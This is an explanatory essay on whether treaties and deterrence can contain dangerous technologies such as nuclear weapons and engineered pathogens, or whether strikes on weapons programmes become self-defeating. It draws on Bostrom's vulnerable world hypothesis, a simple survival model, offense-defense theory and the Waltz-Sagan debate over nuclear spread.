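# Can great powers contain the spread of dangerous technologies, or does fighting the spread become self-destructive?

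## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Some technologies let their holders kill on a vast scale, and technologies tend to get cheaper and easier to copy. Nuclear weapons are the case with the longest record. Nine states have them: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The world had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). More than 2,000 of them were on missiles at high alert. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, count roughly 130 more warheads available for use than a year earlier. Even so, nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist or other non-state group has ever owned one.

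The spread of nuclear weapons has been limited partly because a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are difficult and expensive to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which a bomb could be made from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Millions could then have one, most of them private individuals who sign no treaties and govern no territory. Governments would still have their agreements and threats, but they developed both for dealing with other governments.

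Real technologies fall between these extremes, and their position changes over time. *Counterproliferation Initiative* (1993), a Federation of American Scientists page, reproduces a speech in which Les Aspin, then US defense secretary, said that a country forty years behind the United States in 1993 was where the United States had been in 1953, when it already had fission weapons and was building intercontinental bombers. The supercomputers used to design most American thermonuclear warheads in the 1960s were no more powerful than a 1993 laptop.

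So it matters equally whether agreements and deterrence between powers can keep such a capability in check as more actors acquire it, and at what point the sabotage, air strikes and wars meant to stop the spread do more damage than the spread itself.

### Limiting the spread and fighting it

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to actors that did not have it. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, is an example. Non-proliferation means limiting that spread by agreement, inspection, export control and security guarantees. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, for instance, North Korea accepted limits on its nuclear programme and supervision by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Miller (2020) recounts in *A Nuclear World Transformed* that the arrangement held off a crisis for nearly a decade and collapsed in 2002.

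Counter-proliferation means stopping or reversing spread by coercion, including sabotage, threats and armed attack. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility in 1981 is the standard example. Aspin's speech launched a Pentagon programme under this name, but he used the word more broadly, to include missile defence and protection for troops as well as munitions for reaching underground plants. He argued that persuading governments and denying them materials would no longer be enough. He also expected the new military effort to strengthen the old diplomatic one. That is possible, but the two can also interfere with each other, because inspectors need the host government to let them in, and a government that expects to be bombed has reasons to refuse.

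### Threats, fear and the timing of attacks

Deterrence is preventing an act by threatening harm that outweighs the gain, as the United States did when it threatened to answer a Soviet nuclear attack with its own. Such a threat is weak if a first strike can destroy the forces behind it, as Albert Wohlstetter argued in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* in 1958. One outmoded atomic bomb, dropped from an obsolete aircraft, might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles, so the number of weapons on each side is a poor guide to whether either could retaliate. Deterrence therefore requires a second-strike capability, which is a force that can survive an attack and retaliate. Missile submarines are the usual example, because an attacker has little hope of finding them all at once. Bostrom notes that before both superpowers had reasonably secure second-strike forces, in the mid-1960s,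 American war plans put much more emphasis on striking the Soviet arsenal first in a crisis.

In a study for the French institute Ifri, Forrest Morgan uses "escalation" to mean the tendency of the sides in a conflict to increase the force or breadth of their attacks. *Back to the Brink*, from HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, adds that a step counts as escalation when at least one other party sees it as crossing a threshold. Escalation therefore depends partly on perception. For example, in May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles. Pakistan could have taken this for the start of an attack on its nuclear arsenal, though both governments took steps to avoid further escalation.

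A security dilemma exists when the measures a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) illustrates it with the navies of Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built a powerful navy, Britain saw it as a threat. Jervis thinks the British were partly right about the German ships but overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

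Fear of a rival can also lead a state to attack before the rival does. Such attacks can be pre-emptive or preventive, a distinction that politicians often blur. A pre-emptive attack responds to one that the attacker believes is imminent. Israel's strike on Egypt at the start of the Six-Day War in 1967 is the textbook case, and such attacks are rare. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even if the rival is not preparing to attack. The strike on Osirak was preventive, and so was the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, describes the pre-emptive motive as wanting to strike first rather than second, and the preventive motive as wanting to fight sooner rather than later. International law accepts truly pre-emptive attacks as self-defence and usually rejects preventive ones, but the US National Security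 Strategy of 2002 used "preemption" for both. Attacks on unfinished weapons programmes are nearly always preventive, because a rival cannot be about to use a weapon it has not yet built.

### Three stages of spread

It helps to divide the spread of a capability into three stages. At first only a few great powers have it, later most states have it or could if they chose, and finally small groups or even individuals can get it. Nuclear weapons have spread beyond the great powers but are still far from widely owned. Miller still finds worries from all three stages in the present nuclear order: a triangle of the United States, Russia and China at its core, regional rivalries in South Asia and Northeast Asia, and a fear of nuclear terrorism that has shaped American policy since the Soviet Union broke up and its arsenal looked likely to leak.

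An argument that is sound at one stage may fail at the next. Strategists, for example, had two superpowers a hemisphere apart in mind when they argued that secure second-strike forces keep the peace. India and Pakistan share a border and a history of war. Missiles would travel between them with almost no warning, and a government that doubted its weapons would survive an attack might feel it had to fire them before they were destroyed. Miller judges that regional powers cannot easily reproduce the conditions that kept the superpowers' standoff stable.

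Small groups are difficult to deter for different reasons. A group without cities or territory has little to retaliate against, and some people do not care about retaliation. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few actors who would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them, and points out that deterrence fails against them even when they are certain to be caught.

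Inspection has a similar limit. It relies on a choke point, a scarce material, machine or skill, such as enriched uranium, without which nobody can build the capability. If there is a cheaper method that doesn't need the choke point, inspectors may guard it perfectly without stopping the spread. It is also a mistake to apply reasoning about widely available technologies to those that only a few governments have. That one person in a million might want to destroy a city is alarming if millions of people could do it, but we can infer very little from it about the nine governments with nuclear weapons.

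All this takes place in what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition, his name for the way the world is currently ordered. It has three features:

1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. No state has surveillance and interception reliable enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups on its territory to do illegal things, even things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
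2. Limited capacity for global governance. States have no dependable way of solving problems that require them to act together, particularly when vital security interests are involved.
3. Diverse motivations. A large population of people and states acts from the ordinary human range of motives. Many act substantially from self-interest, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

The condition is *semi*-anarchic because police forces and treaties exist and do a good deal, but they are not reliable enough for a danger in which even one failure could be disastrous. Weak policing matters most once small groups can obtain the capability, while weak global governance is a problem even when only two states have it. Washington and Moscow both acknowledged the nuclear threat they lived under for decades, and could have greatly reduced it by scrapping most of their warheads, but they managed only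 limited disarmament.

### Two positions

On one view, shared fear gives great powers a reason to cooperate, because each would lose enormously in a war fought with such weapons and would also lose if the weapons spread. Proponents hope this leads to mutual restraint, in which actors refrain from building or using a capability because others refrain too.

According to Jervis, cooperation becomes more likely when its rewards grow, when there is less to gain from cheating, when a breakdown would hurt everyone more, and when each side expects the other to keep its word. It also becomes more likely when being cheated does less harm. He gives this condition great weight because a state that can survive being cheated has time to wait and see. Nuclear weapons make a breakdown about as painful as anything could. Secure second-strike forces make cheating survivable, since a rival that secretly builds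 some extra warheads still cannot disarm the other side. Defenders of this position can point to eight decades without nuclear use and to the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons, which Bostrom credits partly to treaties and other efforts against proliferation.

The opposing position starts from the same fear but expects each new holder to give someone a reason to strike. A rival's weapons programme is easiest to destroy before it has produced a weapon, so anyone who fears the weapon is under pressure to attack before then. Promises of good behaviour offer limited reassurance because, as Jervis observes, leaders who are content with the world as it is cannot bind their successors to stay content. He also argues that the easier a state is to destroy, the more reason it has to attack at slight provocation instead of waiting, and technologies of mass destruction make states easier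 to destroy. Some people who accept this reasoning conclude that threatened states should strike early, while others conclude that the strikes will become a greater danger than the weapons.

Recent events offer some support to both sides. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and in May the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended a third review conference in a row without an agreed outcome, as SIPRI records. Yet India and Pakistan fought in 2025 and stopped. Much seems to depend on whether the frightened state believes it can still remove the threat without unbearable losses. Fear makes it more likely to attack if it believes this, and to bargain if it doesn't.

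### When counter-proliferation becomes self-destructive

Counter-proliferation is self-destructive when its expected harm to those who practise it exceeds the harm it prevents. "Expected" means weighted by probability. Suppose a rival's programme carries a 4 per cent chance of leading to an attack that would kill a million of a state's citizens, or 40,000 expected deaths. A strike that halves the chance prevents 20,000 of them. If the strike also has a 3 per cent chance of starting a war that would kill a million of the same citizens, it causes 30,000 expected deaths and is self-destructive, even though it would probably not start such a war. A strike that turned out well may therefore still have been a bad decision. The test leaves out harm to the country under attack, so an operation can pass it and still be unlawful or cruel.

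The harm can come back to the attacker in four ways.

A strike, or the threat of one, can cause further spread. Miller says that North Korea's fear of attack appears genuine, that the United States has threatened the country in various ways, and that North Korea probably sees its weapons as necessary to its security, perhaps its survival. Other governments can also conclude that they need nuclear weapons to be secure. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, says that influential people, including some world leaders, now advocate nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack.

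A limited attack can also widen into a larger war. Israel, joined by the United States, bombed Iranian nuclear sites during a twelve-day conflict in June 2025. Another war began on 28 February 2026, and attackers hit nuclear facilities again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The first campaign did not settle the dispute, though the order of events does not prove that it caused the second.

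Iran also shows how strikes can destroy inspection and trust. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that the IAEA has had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025 and cannot verify the state of Iran's stockpile of near weapons-grade uranium. Iran told the agency in November 2026 that it would not discuss monitoring under American threats of further attack, but reaffirmed that it would resume its obligations when conditions allowed. Inspectors have never visited an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that six days after the agency circulated its report, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling". The 2025 campaign did destroy or badly damage Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA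 increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The attackers gained delay but lost knowledge, and whether that was worthwhile depends on what Iran has done since, which inspectors can no longer check.

Finally, the effort to stay ahead of a dangerous rival can create tools that then spread. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, shows how this can happen, although it was a race to build a weapon and not an attack on another country's programme. Many of its scientists justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, and they carried on after Germany's defeat. Spies inside the project passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949. Bostrom cites an estimate that Soviet scientists would have built one without the spies within another year or two.

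## How wide access can lead to catastrophe

The bomb made from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass comes from Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, which starts from real events.

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard, annoyed that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine", went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Suppose that a bomb could be made from materials as common as metal and glass, and that Szilard had realised this too. He would want other physicists to stop publishing on the subject. If he didn't tell them why, most would carry on, and if he did, more people would know the secret. With Einstein's help he might persuade Washington to ban nuclear physics altogether, but the physicists who lost their jobs would wonder why, and some would guess right. Scientists abroad would discover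 the method independently. The government could try to confiscate the ingredients instead, but no modern society can do without metal, and pieces of broken glass would remain easy to find for a very long time.

Bostrom describes two possible outcomes. In the milder one, extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what happens destroy many cities. The survivors abandon the remaining cities, give up glass and electricity, and live under constant surveillance, with execution on the spot for anyone who keeps forbidden materials. In the worse one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more.

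Nobody has found such a technology. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He sets this threshold well below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, such as much heavier policing or a world government. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

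### Too many holders or too much temptation

Easy nukes are an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that devastation is extremely likely. Almost everyone who could build the bomb would choose not to, but the few who would, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual," would be enough to cause that devastation.

A Type-2a vulnerability requires only a few powerful actors who can devastate civilization and have strong incentives to do it. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which navies can easily track missile submarines and nobody can detect a missile launch in time to respond. Whichever superpower struck first would escape almost unharmed, or would at least believe so, and each would know that the other had worked this out. Leaders with ordinary motives and no wish to destroy the world might then do it out of fear.

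His other two types have less to do with how far a weapon spreads. In Type-2b, many actors each do slight damage that adds up to devastation, as drivers and factory owners would if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is. In Type-0, a technology carries a hidden risk that its inventors miss. American physicists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954 to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. Some of their colleagues had earlier calculated that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere, and luckily they were right.

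The more damage each use of a weapon does, the harder the weapon can be to make and still create a Type-1 vulnerability. In a case Bostrom calls "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people working for a year can make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Groups like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, would become much more dangerous, but most cities, and civilization, would probably survive. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same team can spend a year making a pathogen that kills billions when released in one place. Bostrom expects civilization to last a few years at most in that case, since only one team has to succeed. Both Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

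### A model of many holders

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, by the physician John Sotos (2021), uses a model that can quantify this risk. The essay mainly argues that engineered plagues are a nearer danger than superintelligent AI, but the model applies to any weapon that could end civilization.

Suppose E holders can each end civilization, each has the same probability P of doing so in any given year, and they act independently. Civilization survives one holder for one year with probability 1 − P. It survives all E holders for a year with probability (1 − P) multiplied by itself E times, and it survives all of them for y years with probability

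(1 − P)^(Ey).

Setting this equal to one half and solving for y gives the median lifetime, y = ln 0.5 / (E ln(1 − P)). For small P, ln(1 − P) is very close to −P, so the median lifetime is about 0.7/(EP) years. Under this approximation, doubling either the number of holders or the chance that each of them acts halves the median lifetime. A yearly risk of about 0.009 can come from nine holders who each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of acting, which looks like Type-2a, or from 9,000 holders who each have a one-in-a-million chance, which looks like Type-1.

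Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the United Nations has 193 members. The value 0.001 is only an illustration.

| Holders | Median lifetime if P is 0.001 a year | P that gives a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | about 77 years | about 0.00012 (1 in 8,500 a year) |
| 193 | under 4 years | about 0.0000055 (1 in 183,000 a year) |

If every state had such a weapon, each would have to be about 21 times as safe as each of the nine current owners for the world to be no worse off.

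For biology, Sotos had to estimate E, so he used PubMed, the index of biomedical research, to count the people who wrote at least five papers between 2008 and 2015 with "genetic techniques" as a major keyword. He found about 180,000. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ended civilization, the median lifetime would be 3.8 years.

This count is rough, because many people who publish on genetic techniques could not make a pandemic virus, and some people who could (in secret state laboratories, for example) don't publish. Sotos admits that it is only a proxy and that knowledge might be useless without money for staff and equipment, so he also counts the people and families rich enough to pay for the project. If it cost $10 billion, 228 in the world could pay for it. If it cost $1 billion, 2,755 could, about twelve times as many. At the same one-in-a-million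 chance, this larger group would give a median lifetime of 251 years.

P is more of a guess than E. Sotos thinks one in a million is probably too low, but he has no data on it. The years since his count provide a weak test. With 180,000 holders at one in a million, civilization would have had about a one-in-six chance of surviving the ten years after 2015. It survived, which suggests that E, P or both are lower than these figures, but it could also have been luck.

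### Relaxing the assumptions

The model assumes that holders act independently. If they tend to act at the same time, the same P produces a lower yearly risk, because several attacks in one year can end civilization only once. In the extreme case, nine holders either all attack in a given year or all refrain, so the yearly risk is 0.001 instead of 0.009, and the median lifetime rises from 77 years to 693. Imitation increases the risk, because one attack gives other people the idea and raises their P. Bostrom expects this after a first attack with an easy nuke. Imitation doesn't matter if the first attack ends civilization, but it could matter a great deal if civilization can withstand dozens of attacks. States also react to one another's threats, which may lower P through deterrence or raise it through fear.

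The yearly risk can also change over time, and civilization's chance of survival depends heavily on whether the danger is permanent or temporary. Suppose nine holders start at 0.001 each, and better institutions then halve the yearly risk every 20 years. The yearly risks add up to a finite total, which gives civilization about a 77 per cent chance of never ending this way. If the number of holders instead doubles every 20 years and P stays at 0.001, the median lifetime drops from 77 years under constant risk to about 38.

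Some holders are also more dangerous than others. Sotos shows that, as long as the probabilities are small, a holder with three times the usual P can be counted as three holders. A single reckless holder can therefore add more risk than all the others combined. If one of the 2,755 rich people and families he considers had a P of 15 per cent per year, the median lifetime would fall from 251 years to 4.2.

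Variation in P among holders lowers the chance of survival even when the average P stays the same. The chance of survival is the product of all the (1 − P) terms, and when numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest if they are equal. If two holders each have a 50 per cent chance of acting in a year, the chance of surviving that year is 25 per cent. If one has a 90 per cent chance and the other 10 per cent, it is 9 per cent. The effect is very small when the probabilities are small. Concentrating the nine holders' total P of 0.009 in one of them shortens the median lifetime by about four months.

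Uncertainty about a P that all the holders share has the opposite effect and raises the expected chance of lasting a century. Say there are nine holders and P is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.0019, which averages 0.001. If P were known to be 0.001, the chance of lasting a century would be 41 per cent. It is 91 per cent with the lower value and 18 per cent with the higher one, so the expected chance is about 55 per cent. Not knowing P doesn't make anyone safer. The expected chance is higher because P may be low, and the lower value raises the chance of survival by more than the higher value reduces it.

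The nuclear record can narrow this uncertainty a little. The nine nuclear states have had the bomb for a combined total of roughly 500 holder-years without a nuclear war that devastated civilization. The chance of such a record would be less than 1 per cent if P were 0.01, about 60 per cent if it were 0.001, and 95 per cent if it were 0.0001. The record is therefore strong evidence against very high values of P, but it hardly helps distinguish between 0.001 and 0.0001, which give nine holders a median time to catastrophe of 77 and 770 years respectively.

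The assumption that one use ends everything matters most. It fits bio-doom but not single nuclear bombs, two of which have already destroyed cities. If each attack killed a million people, it would take about 1,200 attacks to reach Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent. With 180,000 holders, each with a one-in-a-million chance of attacking in a given year, an attack would come about once every five or six years, and 1,200 of them would take more than 6,000 years. That world would be horrible, but its population would have time to recover between attacks. To do the same damage in little more than a year, the weapon would have to be available to a billion people. Bostrom's own argument about easy nukes also relies on many attackers, with hundreds of people each destroying at least one city rather than one person destroying hundreds.

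### Attack and defence

The model also leaves out defence, though it is easy to add. If defences stopped 99 attempts in 100, P would fall by a factor of 100, and the median lifetime for the 180,000 biologists would rise from 3.8 years to about 385. It is much harder to say whether anyone could build such defences.

Sotos is pessimistic about defence because a microbe can spread widely before anyone has developed and distributed a countermeasure. The defender has to prepare for every method an attacker might choose. Repairing a living body is harder than damaging it, and a vaccine, unlike a weapon, has to be safe. Scientists developed covid vaccines with unprecedented speed, but they still have none for HIV after 40 years of trying. An airborne virus that spread unnoticed for years before it killed, as HIV does, would be far worse than covid or HIV.

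These are reasons to expect the attacker to be ahead at the start. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that the offence-defence balance (the relative ease of attacking and defending) can change as both sides invest more, even when they always spend the same amount as each other.

In one of their models, when both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later. The model concerns "zero days", software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a program has ten flaws and both sides search for them at random. If each side finds one, the attacker will have 0.9 usable flaws on average, because the defender has probably found a different one. If each finds five, the average rises to 2.5. If each finds nine, it falls back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has none.

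Armies show the same pattern. When a defender has too few troops to cover its border, an invader can concentrate on a weak point and break through. France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of border fortifications, along the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and Germany attacked through the gap in 1940. With enough troops and concrete, France could have defended the whole border.

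Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are together enough to produce this pattern. A defender who fully covers a point of attack must be able to hold it. With enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every point. At some lower level of investment, there must be gaps worth exploiting. Finally, the attack must achieve something if, and only if, it gets through at one or more points.

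Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and would get in one another's way if a defender launched too many at once. Suppose each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of hitting its target. On average, one missile gets through when ten interceptors meet ten missiles, and a hundred get through when a thousand meet a thousand, so the target is worse off when both sides invest more.

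They leave pathogens and terrorism to future work, and the answer for pathogens isn't obvious. Good air filtration and very fast vaccine production might cover most points of attack at once, whatever the microbe. But when one release can kill billions, "most" may not be enough, and these defences have to be in place before the first serious attempt. Even if defence eventually wins, the early period when attack has the advantage could be fatal.

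Harm can sometimes fall as attacking gets easier. In the two-state model of *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defence has a large advantage, since they need few weapons to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they pay for large arsenals and still fight large wars. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. This result applies to wars that states can survive, so it is no reason to expect less harm from a pathogen, which could kill billions even in a quick attack.

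### Is the hypothesis right?

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), doubts that the world is drifting towards easy nukes. He has yet to see a data series showing that guns, bombs, germs, planes and computers allow ever smaller groups to do ever more damage, as people often warn. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claims that one person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked at an index of the killing power of weapons throughout history and found that it rises steeply until the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, though, the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons have about equal killing power, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. One of Hanson's readers replied that someone who steals a weapon doesn't have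 to pay what it cost to build.

Hanson's point is a good one against anyone who thinks the trend is already visible. It is weaker against the hypothesis itself, which requires only one sufficiently bad invention, and that could come without any earlier trend. A chart of the power of explosives drawn in 1938 would have given no hint of Hiroshima. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the top American military officer at the end of the Second World War and a former teacher of physics and chemistry, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off, "and I speak as an expert in explosives".

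Hanson also worries that extreme cases make bad policy. For every unlikely disaster that stronger government might prevent, someone can imagine an unlikely disaster that it might cause, and the two are very hard to weigh against each other. Bostrom says almost nothing about the disasters government might cause, because he considers the drawbacks of surveillance and world government already well known. Hanson thinks anyone who looks for new benefits of government should look for new drawbacks too. That seems fair, but it is an objection to the remedies, and the world could be vulnerable even if every remedy would do more harm than good.

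Nielsen takes the hypothesis more seriously, and asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions for doing immense damage, which would be almost impossible to govern. The opposite view, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to ever appear. He thinks most people in science and technology assume this without having argued for it. He doubts it partly because the energy in a nuclear explosion is surprisingly cheap. A kiloton's worth of electricity would cost around $50,000, while an American B83 bomb costs about $8,000 per kiloton. Before physicists understood the details, nobody could have known that fissile material would be the hard part of building a bomb.

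He also concedes that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way. Finding a recipe for ruin would show that one exists, but not that civilizations almost inevitably stumble on one, and nobody should try it. Failing to find one would prove little, because the possible technologies vastly outnumber those that people will ever explore. The danger of an invention also depends on its surroundings as well as on physics. Whether a virus causes a pandemic depends on the immune systems of the people exposed to it, and fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines, building codes and flame-resistant materials. The order in which inventions arrive may therefore determine whether a given one is a catastrophe.

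Some people see evidence of this danger in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other civilizations when the universe seems to have so much room for them. Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, argues that every species that learns to build spacecraft also learns to engineer its own biology, and dies when one individual designs a pathogen that kills everybody. This explanation requires nearly every civilization to die, since even if 99 per cent destroyed themselves, the rest should still be visible. A constant yearly risk like the one in Sotos's model would be enough, because only about one civilization in 10^24 would be left after 80 median lifetimes. However, *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, 2018) shows that once scientists account for their uncertainty about how often life and intelligence arise, there is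 a substantial chance that humans are alone in the observable universe. If they are, the absence of other civilizations is not evidence that engineered pathogens destroy them, and gives no reason for pessimism.

The world's survival so far is also weak evidence that there is no trivially easy way to destroy it. Optimists say that if one existed, it would have happened by accident already. Nielsen replies that accidents have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, even over billions of years. Someone who understands the science can go straight to the dangerous ones.

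Bostrom's hypothesis compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where most are white, some are grey, and a black one destroys the civilization that draws it. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the philosopher of science Ćirković argues that this comparison wrongly treats invention as random. He says engineers build new technologies step by step from neighbouring ones, so researchers could map which technologies are possible, identify in advance those that would destroy civilization, and avoid developing them. He compares these researchers to a car mechanic, who can tell which parts are likely to fail without knowing all of the car's thousands of parts.

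Such a map might help people foresee technologies a few steps away from existing ones. It would have helped less with the chain reaction, which Szilard thought of on a walk a day after the leading expert had called the whole idea moonshine. The map could also be dangerous. Nielsen suspects that for some recipes, knowing that the thing is possible gets people most of the way to making it. In those cases, whoever draws the map faces Szilard's dilemma again.

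Ćirković also objects that the apocalyptic residual isn't a fixed group. He proposes that totalitarian rule creates many of its members. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence, and he doesn't estimate the effect's size. But if the effect exists, heavy surveillance could backfire. For example, a system that stopped half of all attempts but tripled the number of people who wanted to make one would raise the risk by half.

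### When access becomes catastrophic

Access to a dangerous capability leads to catastrophe when the following conditions hold together:

1. **Attempts are frequent.** If one success is enough, a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century requires the number of holders times the yearly chance that each succeeds to stay below about 0.001. A few strongly tempted holders can exceed this as easily as a multitude of mostly harmless ones.
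2. **The damage adds up faster than people can recover.** One release may be enough for a pathogen that kills billions, while attacks that each kill a million have to come by the hundreds.
3. **Defences have gaps when the attempts come.** It doesn't help if defenders could have closed them ten years later.
4. **Nothing holds the numbers down.** No choke point limits who can build the capability, and neither punishment nor policing makes each holder safer as holders multiply.
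5. **The danger lasts.** A yearly risk that shrinks quickly may leave a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but even a small one is eventually fatal if it never shrinks.

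## Whether deterrence holds among many armed states

Suppose every government had owned a few nuclear warheads since 1950. How many times would somebody have used one in war by now?

If many states had acquired nuclear weapons, optimists would expect very few wars between them. Saddam Hussein might not have invaded Iran in 1980 if Iran could have destroyed Baghdad, and fear might have prevented most other wars between states too. A gloomier guess is that wars would have been rarer, but some, including some civil wars, would have destroyed cities. Another possibility is that false alarms and accidents like those of the Cold War would have happened in dozens of countries at once, until one started a nuclear exchange that drew in the rest. Or the great powers might have occupied the uranium mines and disarmed small states by force after the first city or two was destroyed.

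Deterrence among many armed states depends a lot on how each can deliver its weapons and whether those weapons would survive a surprise attack. Nobody had intercontinental missiles in 1950. A poor country with three warheads and no bombers could have smuggled one into a harbour, but a surprise attack might have destroyed all three.

The survival formula in the previous section can't show whether deterrence holds, because it keeps each holder's yearly chance of attacking fixed as the number of holders grows. If deterrence works, that chance should fall as others arm. The dispute is about whether it falls fast enough to offset the growing number of holders.

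### Waltz's argument for more

The best-known optimist is the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) expected the world to have ten, twelve or eighteen nuclear states someday, and argued from five premises that this might make it more peaceful.

1. Rulers want to go on ruling. They needn't be wise or kind, as long as they care about costs. Waltz's examples are Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who both became cautious when punishment threatened their hold on power.
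2. Everyone can see in advance that a nuclear war might cost them everything. In 1914 Germany and France could each hope to win, and expected to survive if they lost. Nuclear weapons make such fine calculations unnecessary, since a government that might lose either two cities or ten has enough reason to stay out.
3. A small force is enough to deter. Waltz asks whether Libya would try to destroy Israel's nuclear weapons if two surviving bombs might fall on Tripoli and Benghazi.
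4. A small force can survive. Warheads are easy to hide and move, so an attacker would have to know how many there were, where they all were, and that nobody would move or fire them first. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but it would not guarantee the rest.
5. The threat to retaliate is believable enough. Retaliation may be pointless once a country has lost its cities, but no attacker can count on the victim to see it that way. A country also usually cares more about keeping its own land than an invader cares about taking it.

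If all five hold, any two nuclear states have very good reasons not to fight each other, whatever their governments are like.

The argument depends mostly on the third and fourth premises, which are plausible for a state with competent engineers and some room to hide things. But Waltz limits the argument in two ways. He expected the spread to be slow, and thought that was fortunate. He also says that deterrence does not cover land whose ownership is in dispute, which leaves out Kashmir.

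He also thought that a world with two great powers is more peaceful than one with several, because with three or more it is harder to tell who threatens whom and who will deal with a threat. He reconciled this with his optimism by predicting that the new nuclear states would be too weak to become great powers. So he was defending a world with two great powers and some states with small arsenals. His argument is less reassuring if China is a third great power, and he never defended a world with 193 nuclear states.

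### Sagan's reply

In *More Will Be Worse*, a chapter revised from a 1994 article, Scott Sagan accepts that peace would be in the new nuclear states' interests. He doubts that they will act on those interests, because large military organisations look after the weapons. Such organisations follow routines and settle for the first acceptable option, and their units compete with one another.

According to Sagan, stable deterrence between two states has three requirements. The state that gets the bomb first must not attack while its rival is still building one. Both must then develop forces that can survive an attack. Both must also prevent accidental or unauthorized use of their weapons.

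He gives five reasons why officers look more kindly than civilians on a preventive war:

- The kind of people who join the military, and the training they get there, make them receptive to the idea that it is better to fight now than later.
- They learn to define victory as defeating the enemy's forces, and give less weight to diplomatic and moral costs.
- They prefer offensive plans and decisive operations, which let them choose the time and place.
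- They plan one step at a time, so they think little about managing the world after the war.
- They regard that world as the politicians' job.

Strong civilian control can restrain these habits, but Sagan expects many new nuclear states to lack it. Some have military governments, and others have civilian leaders who fear a coup and promote officers for loyalty instead of competence.

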